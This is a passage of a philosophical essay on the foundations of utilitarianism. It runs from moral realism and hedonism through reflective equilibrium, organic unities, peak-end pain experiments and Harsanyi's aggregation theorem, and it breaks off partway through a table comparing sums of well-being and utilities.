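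Even if the mechanism works as Railton described, it does not support utilitarianism over similar theories. He said his theory was not equivalent to classical utilitarianism, since he did not assume a single good such as happiness. He also admitted that his historical evidence was too coarse to show whether we should simply maximise people's good or partly care about how it is distributed, or whether a person's good is just pleasure. So we cannot use the history of revolts and reforms to decide whether 15 points for the three friends is better than a more equal 13.

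### Jade and goodness

Sinhababu defended property reduction in a different way, mainly against other realists, such as David Brink and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who think moral properties belong to the natural world but are not identical to any property in the sciences. They modelled this view on Jerry Fodor's account of psychology. A human and a robot could both believe that it is raining, although one has neurons and the other has silicon chips. Psychologists can therefore state regularities about beliefs that neuroscientists cannot state in terms of neurons. On Fodor's view, this is a good reason to accept beliefs as real even if nobody can reduce them to brain states.

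Sinhababu asked whether irreducible moral properties explain any further regularities in the same way. Sayre-McCord had suggested that justice engenders allegiance. But psychologists can explain this without irreducible justice, because people want just treatment and believe that supporting just institutions will help them get it. There are two ways in which a moral explanation could do better:

- It could cover creatures that psychology does not cover. But treating bees or amoebas justly does not win their allegiance.
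- It could fill gaps in the psychology of creatures like us. But the gaps are on the other side. People who profit from injustice often support the unjust, and their desire for profit explains why.

Sinhababu concluded that we have no more reason to believe in irreducible moral properties than in irreducible astrological ones. Biology and upbringing explain why some Capricorns are ambitious. He quoted the philosopher Brian Leiter's remark that some historians explain events by economic facts, but there is no school of "moral historians".

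This criticism also bears on Railton's prediction that a society can become unstable before anyone thinks it unjust. Brink attributed the protests against the South African government to its injustice. Sinhababu thought it implausible that the same protests would have happened if everyone, black and white, had regarded the system as just. Railton could answer that beliefs may keep discontent from showing for a long time. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test.

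If goodness is the same thing as pleasure, it doesn't need to explain anything that pleasure doesn't. Pleasure already has a place in psychology, so we can believe in goodness without adding anything to our list of what exists. That simplicity is an advantage, and identifying the two also answers Harman's complaint that moral facts play no part in our explanations.

A reduction to pleasure would suit only a hedonist, and many people think there are several kinds of good thing. Sinhababu addressed their view with the example of jade. "Jade" refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Geologists explain some things by jadeite and others by nephrite, and need no single property that covers both. But jade still exists, and someone who wants a jade necklace can have one, whereas nobody can have phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released.

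Goodness could be like jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Moore thought that friendship and the appreciation of beauty had value beyond the pleasure they bring. A reductionist who agrees can say that goodness is identical to the property of being either pleasure, friendship or aesthetic appreciation. Each of the three explains something, so each exists, and therefore goodness does too. A follower of Kant can similarly say that wrongness is identical to treating people merely as means.

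Sinhababu wrote that property reduction is compatible with "even the most complex existing normative ethical theories". He presented this flexibility as a strength, and it does help to defend property reduction. But it also means that property reduction cannot help us choose between those theories. A hedonist, a pluralist and a Kantian can agree about psychology and about which properties explain what. They disagree about which of these properties deserve the names "good" and "wrong", and the explanations are the same whoever is right.

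The simplicity of reduction does not favour utilitarianism either, because any theory that identifies moral properties with scientific ones avoids extra, irreducible properties. Someone who counts pleasure, friendship and the appreciation of beauty as good has a longer list of goods than a hedonist, but does not believe in any additional things, since hedonists also accept that friendship and the appreciation of beauty exist.

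### Looking inward at pleasure

Sinhababu has a separate argument that does aim to select hedonism, and with suitable further principles, utilitarianism. In outline, the argument that Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, gives is this:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree about morality on a very large scale, so a great many moral beliefs are false.
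3. The processes that produce most moral beliefs must therefore be unreliable.
4. When error is this widespread, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
5. Introspection, looking inward at what an experience is like, is reliable, and it shows that pleasure is good.
6. No other process gives us reliable knowledge of what is good. We should therefore believe only that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that.

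One of Sinhababu's examples of moral disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, partly because they slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks error on this scale should make us doubt our own moral intuitions too, even if we cannot tell which are mistaken.

For step 5, he compares pleasure with the experience of seeing a lemon. He says that someone who attends to a pleasure can tell that it is good, just as someone who attends to an experience of bright yellow can tell that it is bright. He accepts that people sometimes call pleasures bad, for instance because they feel guilty about sex, but blames this on unreliable emotional reactions.

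The main objection is that introspection may show only that pleasure feels good, or is good for the person who has it. An egoist could agree with that and still see no reason to care about anyone else's pleasure. Sinhababu raises a version of this objection and replies that moral feelings represent things by sharing their emotional tone. Hope and delight are pleasant, so they accurately represent pleasant things, and to be morally good is to be what such feelings accurately represent. He leaves a full defence of this view for another occasion. Without that defence, step 5 assumes much of what he needs to prove.

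He also argues that intuition's success in mathematics would not make it reliable in ethics. A critic can similarly say that our trust in introspection about brightness and pain does not settle whether it can detect moral value. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also rejects arguments from our supposedly direct access to the value of pleasure. If that value is something beyond the pleasure itself, it is hard to see how attending to the pleasure would reveal it. If the value is just the pleasure, introspection has found pleasure, and we still need a reason to call it moral goodness.

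Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends the related view that for an experience to be intrinsically good means for it to feel good. She discusses an objection from Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that pain is bad largely because we fight it, and who points out that a tranquilliser helps even though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that pain has at least two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, and that drugs such as morphine can remove the feeling of badness and leave the sensation.

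Rawlette cites the work of the doctor Paul Brand as evidence that the feeling of badness has effects. Brand designed gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel injuries. The patients ignored the warning signals. When a later version caused real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that neutral information does not. But Korsgaard could accept this evidence, because it does not show whether people avoid pain because it is bad or whether its badness consists in their aversion to it.

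The argument also cannot persuade someone who takes the framework reading. Sinhababu assumes in step 1 that moral facts are objective, and he says he is setting non-cognitivism aside. If moral judgments express attitudes or standards, two people can disagree without either being wrong about the facts.

Finally, he needs to get from the goodness of pleasure to utilitarianism. He relies on principles he takes to be true by virtue of our concepts, such as that a state of affairs is better to the extent that it contains more goodness. He grants that these principles do not rule out deontology, since obligations might still outweigh good consequences. Introspection does not supply a total either, since Cleo and Ben can each attend to their own experience on Saturday, but nobody has an experience worth the total of 15.

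### Moral judgments as data

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the best-known case for building moral theories on ordinary judgments. He started with considered judgments, such as the judgment that religious intolerance is unjust. People make these judgments calmly and confidently, when they know the relevant facts and do not stand to gain from one answer. We then look for principles that fit these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we can revise either one, and we keep revising until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

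He compared this to how a linguist describes a language. Native speakers can tell which sentences are grammatical, although most cannot state the rules. The linguist uses their judgments as data and looks for rules that account for them.

The comparison with linguistics makes reflective equilibrium respectable, but it also shows the method's limits. A linguist's data are evidence about the speakers of a language, not about a correct grammar that would exist even if nobody spoke that way. Harman similarly took moral judgments to be evidence about the people who make them. Someone who treats utilitarianism as a chosen framework can use reflective equilibrium to find out which standard she is prepared to live by. But a utilitarian who wants to show that his theory is true also has to show that considered judgments tend to be correct.

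Another problem is that many considered judgments count against utilitarianism, such as the one about the man in Room 306. Singer's answer is more specific than Hare's point that such cases are unlikely. He argues that we can explain some of these intuitions in a way that undermines them.

Singer's main example, in *Ethics and Intuitions*, was a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer drew on brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and his colleagues, which suggested that the thought of pushing someone produces a stronger emotional reaction. He argued that this reaction evolved when people could harm each other only at close range, and that killing by pulling a switch is too recent for us to have evolved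 a similar response. Since it cannot matter morally how long a method of killing has been available, he thought we should disregard the intuition about the footbridge.

He also rejected Rawls's comparison of moral theory to science. A moral theory is meant to tell us what to do, not to explain why we judge as we do, so it could be correct even if it conflicted with many of our judgments.

Sinhababu goes further and argues that reflective equilibrium cannot justify anything if the beliefs we begin with are unreliable, because agreement with beliefs we ought to give up is no support. This is in some tension with his defence of property reduction, where he mentions reflective equilibrium as one way to find out which property goodness is.

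These replies protect utilitarianism from counterexamples, but they also take away evidence that a utilitarian might want. If considered judgments are data, he can argue that one principle accounts for many of them, though he has to accept that it gets some wrong. He can avoid the counterexamples by denying that the judgments are data, but then he can't cite the theory's simple account of them as evidence for it.

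Singer avoids this choice by discarding intuitions like the one about the footbridge and keeping those he considers rational, such as that five deaths are worse than one. He therefore needs a test that separates the two kinds without already favouring utilitarianism. Railton proposed questioning any intuition that was not significantly shaped by the pressures that move societies towards counting everyone's interests. A deontologist would object that this test assumes morality is about interests. An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit an intuition either, because our concern for other people's suffering very probably evolved too.

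## Whether the value of a whole is the sum of its parts

Utilitarians find the value of an outcome by adding up the well-being in it. Philosophers have tested this method with thought experiments, and psychologists have tested something similar by recording people's pain and then asking how bad it was overall. In both cases people often judge the whole to be better or worse than the sum of its parts. Utilitarians usually reply that the list of parts was incomplete or the judgment was mistaken.

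### Moore's organic unities

Moore held in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that a whole can be worth much more, or much less, than the sum of its parts' values. His main example was a person who is conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness adds little by itself, since people are aware of plenty of dull things. But being aware of something beautiful is very valuable. If a painting in a dark vault is worth 1, and staring at a blank wall is worth 1, looking at the painting might be worth 20.

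Moore called wholes of this kind "organic". Later in *Principia Ethica* he suggested that a criminal's wickedness and the pain of his punishment, though both bad, may together be less bad than the wickedness alone.

He insisted that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it. The number two describes a pair of stones but neither stone alone. Likewise, the painting is still worth 1 while someone looks at it, and the extra 18 belongs only to the whole.

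A hedonist can reply that Moore left out the enjoyment people get from looking at beautiful things. The parts are then the painting (0), the awareness of it (0) and the enjoyment (20), which add up to the value of the whole. We can test this reply by imagining someone who sees that the painting is beautiful but doesn't enjoy it. If Moore still thinks her experience is valuable and the hedonist does not, they disagree mostly about which things are good, not about whether the values of the parts add up.

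Another reply is that our intuitions respond to effects on well-being that the example was supposed to exclude. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and ends well than one with the same moments in reverse order. A hedonist can say that improvement gives people hope and pleasant memories, and that we find it hard to ignore these benefits. Similarly, punishment may deter other criminals. These suspicions are reasonable, but someone who carefully sets these effects aside may still prefer the life that improves.

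### When redescription makes additivity impossible to refute

Sometimes changing the list of parts is clearly right. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) consider someone choosing between a strenuous walk and an afternoon with a book. The walk is more attractive if she spent the morning at a computer than if she spent it playing tennis. So we can't give the walk a fixed value and add it to the value of her morning.

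They solve this by adding up how good each moment feels, rather than how good each activity is. If the walk feels worse after tennis, its moments get lower numbers, so the sum includes the tennis's effect on the walk. This works only if the numbers already include every effect that one part of the day has on another.

We could find those numbers without knowing the value of the whole day, by asking the walker how she feels while she is walking. Numbers chosen only because they produce the right total are different. If a whole has value V and its two parts have values a and b, we can always invent a third part worth V − a − b to make the sum equal V. For the painting, the third part would be worth 20 − 1 − 1 = 18, and we might call it the relation between the viewer and the painting. Or we could say, against Moore, that the painting is worth 19 while someone is looking at it. Both descriptions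 give 20, as Moore's does, and no observation could tell us which is correct.

If defenders of additivity can add a relation to the list of parts whenever they need one, additivity is a bookkeeping convention. To make a claim that could be wrong, they have to fix the parts and their values independently of the value of the whole, as physicists do when they measure the deuteron's binding energy separately from its mass. Classical utilitarians go some way towards this, because they count only pleasure and pain and so cannot add relations to the list. But if the sum differs from people's judgment of the whole, they can still say that the judgment is wrong.

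### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers also add up the factors that make an act right or wrong. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Rachels thought that Jones's behaviour was just as bad as Smith's, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

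Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, challenged the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that, according to Kagan, Rachels assumed that a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. That assumption would hold if each factor added or subtracted a separate amount and the act's moral status were the total.

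One of Kagan's objections is that killing seems far worse than letting die in a different pair of cases. If a single pair were enough to settle the question, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. He also asked why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

Suppose an act's wrongness is the harm multiplied by 3 for killing or 1 for letting die, and then by 0 if the agent acted in self-defence. For the same harm, killing would score three times as high as letting die, except in self-defence, where both would score 0. If we looked only at cases of self-defence, we might wrongly conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters.

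This is awkward for utilitarians who use pairs like Smith and Jones to show that only consequences matter. It is equally awkward for a deontologist who relies on a single pair in which killing seems worse. But Kagan's point does not refute sum-ranking, since a utilitarian adds up well-being and not the factors that make acts wrong. (Kagan himself has defended consequentialism.)

A critic can similarly argue that the same amount of well-being may matter more in one setting than in another. Sen and Williams give the example of a man who does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for a particular woman not to read it. If we measure importance by the strength of desire, his wish about her reading counts for more than his wish about his own. Sen and Williams think it may well count for less, because what she reads is her business. A utilitarian could reply that people are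 happier in the long run if they choose their own books. That may be true, but it does not explain why his wish about her reading should count at full strength in the first place.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses happened to one person.

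If Ana goes to Cleo, Ben loses 3 and Cleo gains 5. If one person lost 3 on Saturday and gained 5 on Sunday, she would gain 2 overall. But Ben and Cleo are different people, and Cleo's gain does not compensate Ben for his loss.

Sen and Williams compared the people in a utilitarian calculation to petrol tanks. Someone working out how much petrol a country uses needs to know the total put into all the tanks, but not which tank got how much. They blamed sum-ranking for merging everyone's utility into one total, which loses the separateness of individuals. Average utilitarians divide that total by the number of people, but this does not recover the lost information.

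The objection does not show that Ana should keep her promise. If she does, Cleo misses out on 5 so that Ben can have 3, and nobody compensates Cleo either. The objection is much stronger when many tiny gains outweigh one large loss. Suppose Ana helps Ben move and then posts a video of him dropping a wardrobe down the stairs. Ben's day falls from 5 to 2, while 400 strangers gain 0.01 each, or 4 in total. Posting the video therefore raises the sum, although none of the strangers would have missed it. Someone who compares people one at a time would set Ben's loss of 3 against each stranger's gain of 0.01.

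The dispute is about whether pleasures in different lives add up in a way that could justify Ben's loss. A utilitarian may reply that people are bad at imagining how 400 small pleasures add up, but this assumes that the pleasures do add up in that way.

### Parfit on persons

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit questioned how deep the distinction between persons is. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the body of one of his two identical brothers, whose own brains no longer work. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. If only one half had survived, most of us would say that Parfit had survived. But he cannot be both survivors, since they are two different people, and there seems to be no reason to say he is one rather than the other.

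Parfit concluded that once we know how bodies, memories and characters are connected, there is nothing further to find out. On this view, which he called reductionism, a person's existence just consists in a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Reductionism is a claim about what people are, so it does not imply that goodness is pleasure or that values add up.

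Parfit thought his view lent some support to utilitarianism. If the unity of a life is less deep than we supposed, then so is the boundary between two lives. It becomes more plausible to care about the quality of experiences and less about who has them. An argument from this view to summing would run roughly as follows:

1. Ben's existence consists in a body and a series of connected experiences, and so does Cleo's.
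2. What separates Ben from Cleo is therefore only which experiences are connected to which.
3. A gain to one person can make up for a loss to another unless some deeper fact separates them.
4. Ana should therefore consider only the sum.

Step 3 is a claim about what matters, which does not follow from the facts in the first two steps. Someone can agree with everything Parfit says about persons and still think that those connections make compensation possible. On Sunday, Ben will remember his own bad Saturday but not Cleo's Saturday, and a good Sunday may make up for his own.

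The same facts could also count against summing. Parfit noted that an old man may be only weakly connected to the child he once was. We might then think that burdening the child for the old man's benefit is rather like burdening one person for another's. If so, we should worry about fair distribution within lives as well as between them.

Even if we ignore the boundaries between people entirely, we still need a rule for combining their experiences. We could add them up, take the average, or try to make the worst experience less bad. Parfit's account of what persons are does not determine which rule we should use.

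In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard replied to Parfit that people have to think of themselves as unified because they have to act, whatever the metaphysics turns out to be. Ana wants to keep her word and to comfort Cleo, but she has only one body and can't be in both places. To decide, she has to think of herself as choosing between these desires, and not just as the place where they compete. Most of what people do also takes time. If Ana packs Ben's boxes in the morning, she is counting on herself to help unload them in the afternoon. Korsgaard thought Parfit overlooked this because he saw people mainly as having experiences and not as leading lives.

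Korsgaard's argument explains well why persons could matter as units even if Parfit is right about what they consist of. It works less well for infants and many animals, which can suffer but do not make plans. A utilitarian could also accept that Ben must see himself as a single agent but still ask why this should affect how Ana ranks the outcomes. Korsgaard's argument needs a premise about the importance of agency, just as Parfit's needs one about the importance of experiences.

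### How people judge painful episodes

Rawls did not object to adding up gains and losses within one life. Psychologists have found that people generally don't judge episodes in their own lives that way.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people read someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. If the discomfort simply added up, the longer series would be worse, with a total of 19 rather than 15. But the average of the worst and last ratings is lower for the longer series, at (8 + 4)/2 = 6, than for the shorter one, at (8 + 8)/2 = 8. Psychologists call this pattern of judging an experience by its worst and last moments the peak-end rule.

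In their own experiment, 32 male students at the University of California put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, but the student kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. The researchers then asked each student which trial he would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

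The students had reported their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them it fell clearly during the extra half-minute, from an average of about 8.5 to 4.4. If we treat their pain as steady for the first minute and then falling evenly, the two ways of scoring the trials are:

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (pain × seconds) | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 510 + 6.45 × 30 ≈ 704 |
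| Average of worst and last moments | 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 |

Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial. Only 5 of the other 11, whose pain hardly fell, chose it. In a second experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Most of the original students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices, and one muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

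Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in hospital patients. They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, the average of the worst and final pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. The correlation for duration was only 0.03, even though the procedures varied a great deal in length. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.)

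In a later experiment, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end. The extra time was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others.

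That difference is fairly small and does not show that patients preferred more pain. The modified procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain in them was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the modified group and 99 for the ordinary group, so the totals were nearly equal. The peak-end rule was not the best predictor in this trial either. Average pain correlated with the patients' ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain.

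*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. It found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations, and almost no effect of duration. But a plain average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well.

The peak-end rule also seems to fail for some kinds of experience. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The researchers expected to replicate an earlier finding that people are less satisfied with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone, but they did not. The rule may not hold for whole days either. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study in which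 people's judgments of a day mostly followed the time-weighted average of their feelings and were largely unaffected by how the day ended.

These results make the peak-end rule look less general than the early experiments suggested. But they don't support the idea that people add up moments, because an average is not a sum. Ten minutes and an hour of the same pain have the same average, but the hour contains six times as much pain. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much discomfort people remembered, while the total did not.

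### The axioms of "Back to Bentham?"

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed a measure of how good or bad an episode really was, as distinct from how people remember it. It starts from what they call instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with zero for a neutral feeling. A profile is a record of instant utility over time. Their three main axioms say how the total utility of a profile should behave:

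1. Adding a neutral period to a profile does not change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment does not lower total utility.
3. If we replace one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility, the total utility of the whole profile goes up.

They proved that, with a technical condition about continuity, these axioms hold if and only if we can rank profiles by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

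where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. The function v converts instant utility into value. It never decreases as u rises, and v(0) = 0. The integral adds up the values of all the moments, so this is Edgeworth's sum of pleasure over time, apart from the conversion by v.

A simplified version of the proof divides an episode into three equal periods with instant utilities x, y and z. Axiom 3 implies that how we rank two versions of one part does not depend on what happens in the rest. By an earlier theorem, we can then write the total as a sum, V₁(x) + V₂(y) + V₃(z), with a possibly different function for each period. Axiom 1 makes the three functions the same, because the episodes (x, 0, 0) and (0, x, 0) both consist of x plus neutral time and so must have the same total. Dividing the episode into more and more periods turns the sum into the integral.

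A fourth axiom removes the need for v. Under this axiom, if one profile is better than another, it stays better when we raise instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in both. The total is then the integral of instant utility.

On this measure the order of moments makes no difference, so a day that gets better is worth as much as the same day in reverse. This follows from the starting assumption that an hour at a given level of feeling is equally valuable whenever it happens. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems both in this neutrality about time and in Axiom 3, the separability assumption. *Back to Kahneman* raises a practical difficulty, that it may be hard to find episodes independent enough to add up. For instance, if a colonoscopy finds a tumour, the result may change how the patient feels about everything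 that follows.

### Mistakes in the judges

The summing rule is a standard for judging how people evaluate episodes, not a description of how they do it, because nobody gives it up when people evaluate episodes differently. Kahneman and his colleagues found that people preferred the longer cold-water trial and concluded, as a utilitarian would, that the people had made a mistake. Physicists, by contrast, concluded that masses do not simply add up when they found that the deuteron is lighter than its parts combined.

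That doesn't make the standard arbitrary. The students would presumably have taken a dry towel after 60 seconds if someone had offered one. When people see the ratings for a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the one with less pain. So choosing the long trial does look like a mistake by the students' own standards.

But the principle they accept here is only that adding pain to an episode makes it worse. Axioms 1 and 2 are enough to give us that, and the sum also requires Axiom 3. To see the difference, suppose someone gives special importance to the worst moment. She measures how bad an episode is by multiplying pain by minutes and then adding the worst level of pain. Episode A is one minute at level 9, and episode B is four minutes at level 3. She also considers each of them after another minute at level 9:

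| Episode | Pain × minutes | Worst level | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Level 9 for a minute, then A | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Level 9 for a minute, then B | 21 | 9 | 30 |

Under her rule, A is worse than B when each happens alone, but B is worse if the patient has already had a minute at level 9. The rule therefore breaks Axiom 3. It never counts extra pain as an improvement, so she would also say that the students chose wrongly. The experiments give us no reason to prefer the sum to her rule.

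Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that their measure applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced pleasure and pain a relevant criterion, and that they are not endorsing Bentham's view of human action. Their axioms concern profiles that one person could have, so they do not establish whether Cleo's gain can make up for Ben's loss. That was Rawls's question, and Harsanyi tried to answer it with a theorem of his own.

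Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if patients will then judge it less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. A utilitarian would count the extra pain against prolonging the procedure, but would also count the later effects. Some patients might dread their next colonoscopy less, and some might come back for a test that saves their lives. In the randomised trial, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending later had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily have been due to chance, although the effect was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and test results.

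## What the theorems about adding utilities prove

The classical utilitarians gave very little argument for adding up different people's well-being. Harsanyi supplied one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), proving that anyone who accepts certain conditions about risk must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His critics accept the mathematics but doubt that these utilities are amounts of well-being.

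### Utilities from gambles

Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a ranking of gambles. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain how to construct these utilities.

Suppose that on Saturday Cleo could get a visit from Ana, a phone call, a text message or nothing. We give the visit a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. To find the phone call's utility, we look for a gamble between the visit and nothing that would be exactly as good for Cleo. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the visit, the call has a utility of 0.6. If a text message is as good as a 20% chance of the visit, it has a utility of 0.2.

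Now suppose a coin toss decides between the call and the text message. We can replace each with the gamble that is equally good. Cleo's chance of a visit is then ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4, so the coin toss has a utility of 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. Because of how we constructed the scale, the utility of any gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is called expected utility.

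The construction works only if the ranking of prospects obeys four axioms. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.)

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if a prospect lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is better than it and some other gamble between them is worse.
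- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.

The zero and the unit of Cleo's utility scale are arbitrary. We could multiply all the utilities by 10 and add 3, and they would describe the same ranking. But the ratios between differences are fixed. The step from a text message to a call (0.4) is twice the step from nothing to a text message (0.2), and it stays twice as large whatever zero and unit we choose.

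### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three conditions:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the axioms too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

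Harsanyi himself wrote about preferences, not about what is good for people, but the mathematics is the same. It follows that we can represent the overall ranking by

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where each u is a person's utility and each a is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an elementary proof, which goes as follows for two people. The pair (b, c) stands for an outcome in which Ben's utility is b and Cleo's is c, both between 0 and 1. V is the overall utility, and we set V(0, 0) = 0.

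1. Compare two plans that depend on a coin toss. Under the matched plan, heads gives (b, c) and tails gives (0, 0). Under the split plan, heads gives (b, 0) and tails gives (0, c). Ben has a half chance of b under either plan, and Cleo has a half chance of c. The plans are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.
2. The overall ranking also obeys the axioms, so the two plans have the same expected utility: ½V(b, c) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(b, 0) + ½V(0, c). Since V(0, 0) = 0, this gives V(b, c) = V(b, 0) + V(0, c).
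3. For Ben, a utility of b is as good as a chance b of a utility of 1 and otherwise 0. If Cleo gets 0 in any case, the Pareto condition carries this over to the overall ranking, so V(b, 0) = b × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, c) = c × V(0, 1).
4. Therefore V(b, c) = V(1, 0) × b + V(0, 1) × c. This is a weighted sum, and the weights are V(1, 0) and V(0, 1).

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ben can occur together with any outcome for Cleo. Harsanyi left this assumption unstated until 1992, but it is only a minor problem for a theory that can be applied to merely possible cases.

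The argument depends mostly on comparing the matched plan with the split plan. Let b and c both be 1. Under the matched plan, Ben and Cleo either both have a good day or both have a bad one, while under the split plan exactly one of them has a good day. Each person's prospects are the same under both plans, so the Pareto condition rules out preferring the matched plan, as someone who cares about equality might. It also rules out ranking outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, because the lowest utility is ½ on average under the matched plan and always 0 under the split plan.

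The theorem therefore excludes some rankings that many people find attractive, and they can keep those rankings only by rejecting one of its conditions.

### Equal weights

A ranking that gives Ben a weight of 0.99 and Cleo a weight of 0.01 meets all three conditions. We could hide the weights by multiplying Ben's utilities by 0.99 and Cleo's by 0.01 beforehand, since the units are arbitrary. The formula would then look like an unweighted sum but rank outcomes as before.

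To get equal weights we need to compare people's levels of well-being, and we need a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level, they are equally good. Suppose Ben is at a low level and Cleo at a high one, and then they swap. With the weights already included in the utilities, impartiality and the theorem give

u(Ben, low) + u(Cleo, high) = u(Ben, high) + u(Cleo, low)

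Rearranging this shows that going from low to high adds the same amount to Ben's utility as to Cleo's. This is true of any two levels, so we can use one scale for both people.

Impartiality is a moral principle, though few people would object to it. Comparing different people's levels of well-being is harder. Broome explains in *Modern utilitarianism* that many economists want to base well-being on preferences, which seem to provide no way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Many economists abandoned utilitarianism for that reason. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has to act as if she made such comparisons, just as a rational gambler has to act as if he assigned probabilities, even when the facts do not determine them.

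### The square-root example

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because it gives a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while utilitarians want a sum of well-being. John Weymark formalized the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

Suppose well-being can be measured on a scale that does not depend on gambles, and each person with w units of it has a utility equal to the square root of w. A person with w = 4 has a utility of 2. A coin toss between w = 16 and w = 0 also has a utility of 2, the average of 4 and 0. So the toss is only as good for her as a certain 4, although it gives her 8 units of well-being on average. Risk to her well-being therefore counts considerably against how good an option is for her.

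Now compare two outcomes for two people:

| | Well-being (w) | Sum of well-being | Utilities (√w) | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| Outcome B | 6 and 6 | 12 | 2.45 and 2.45 | 4.90 |

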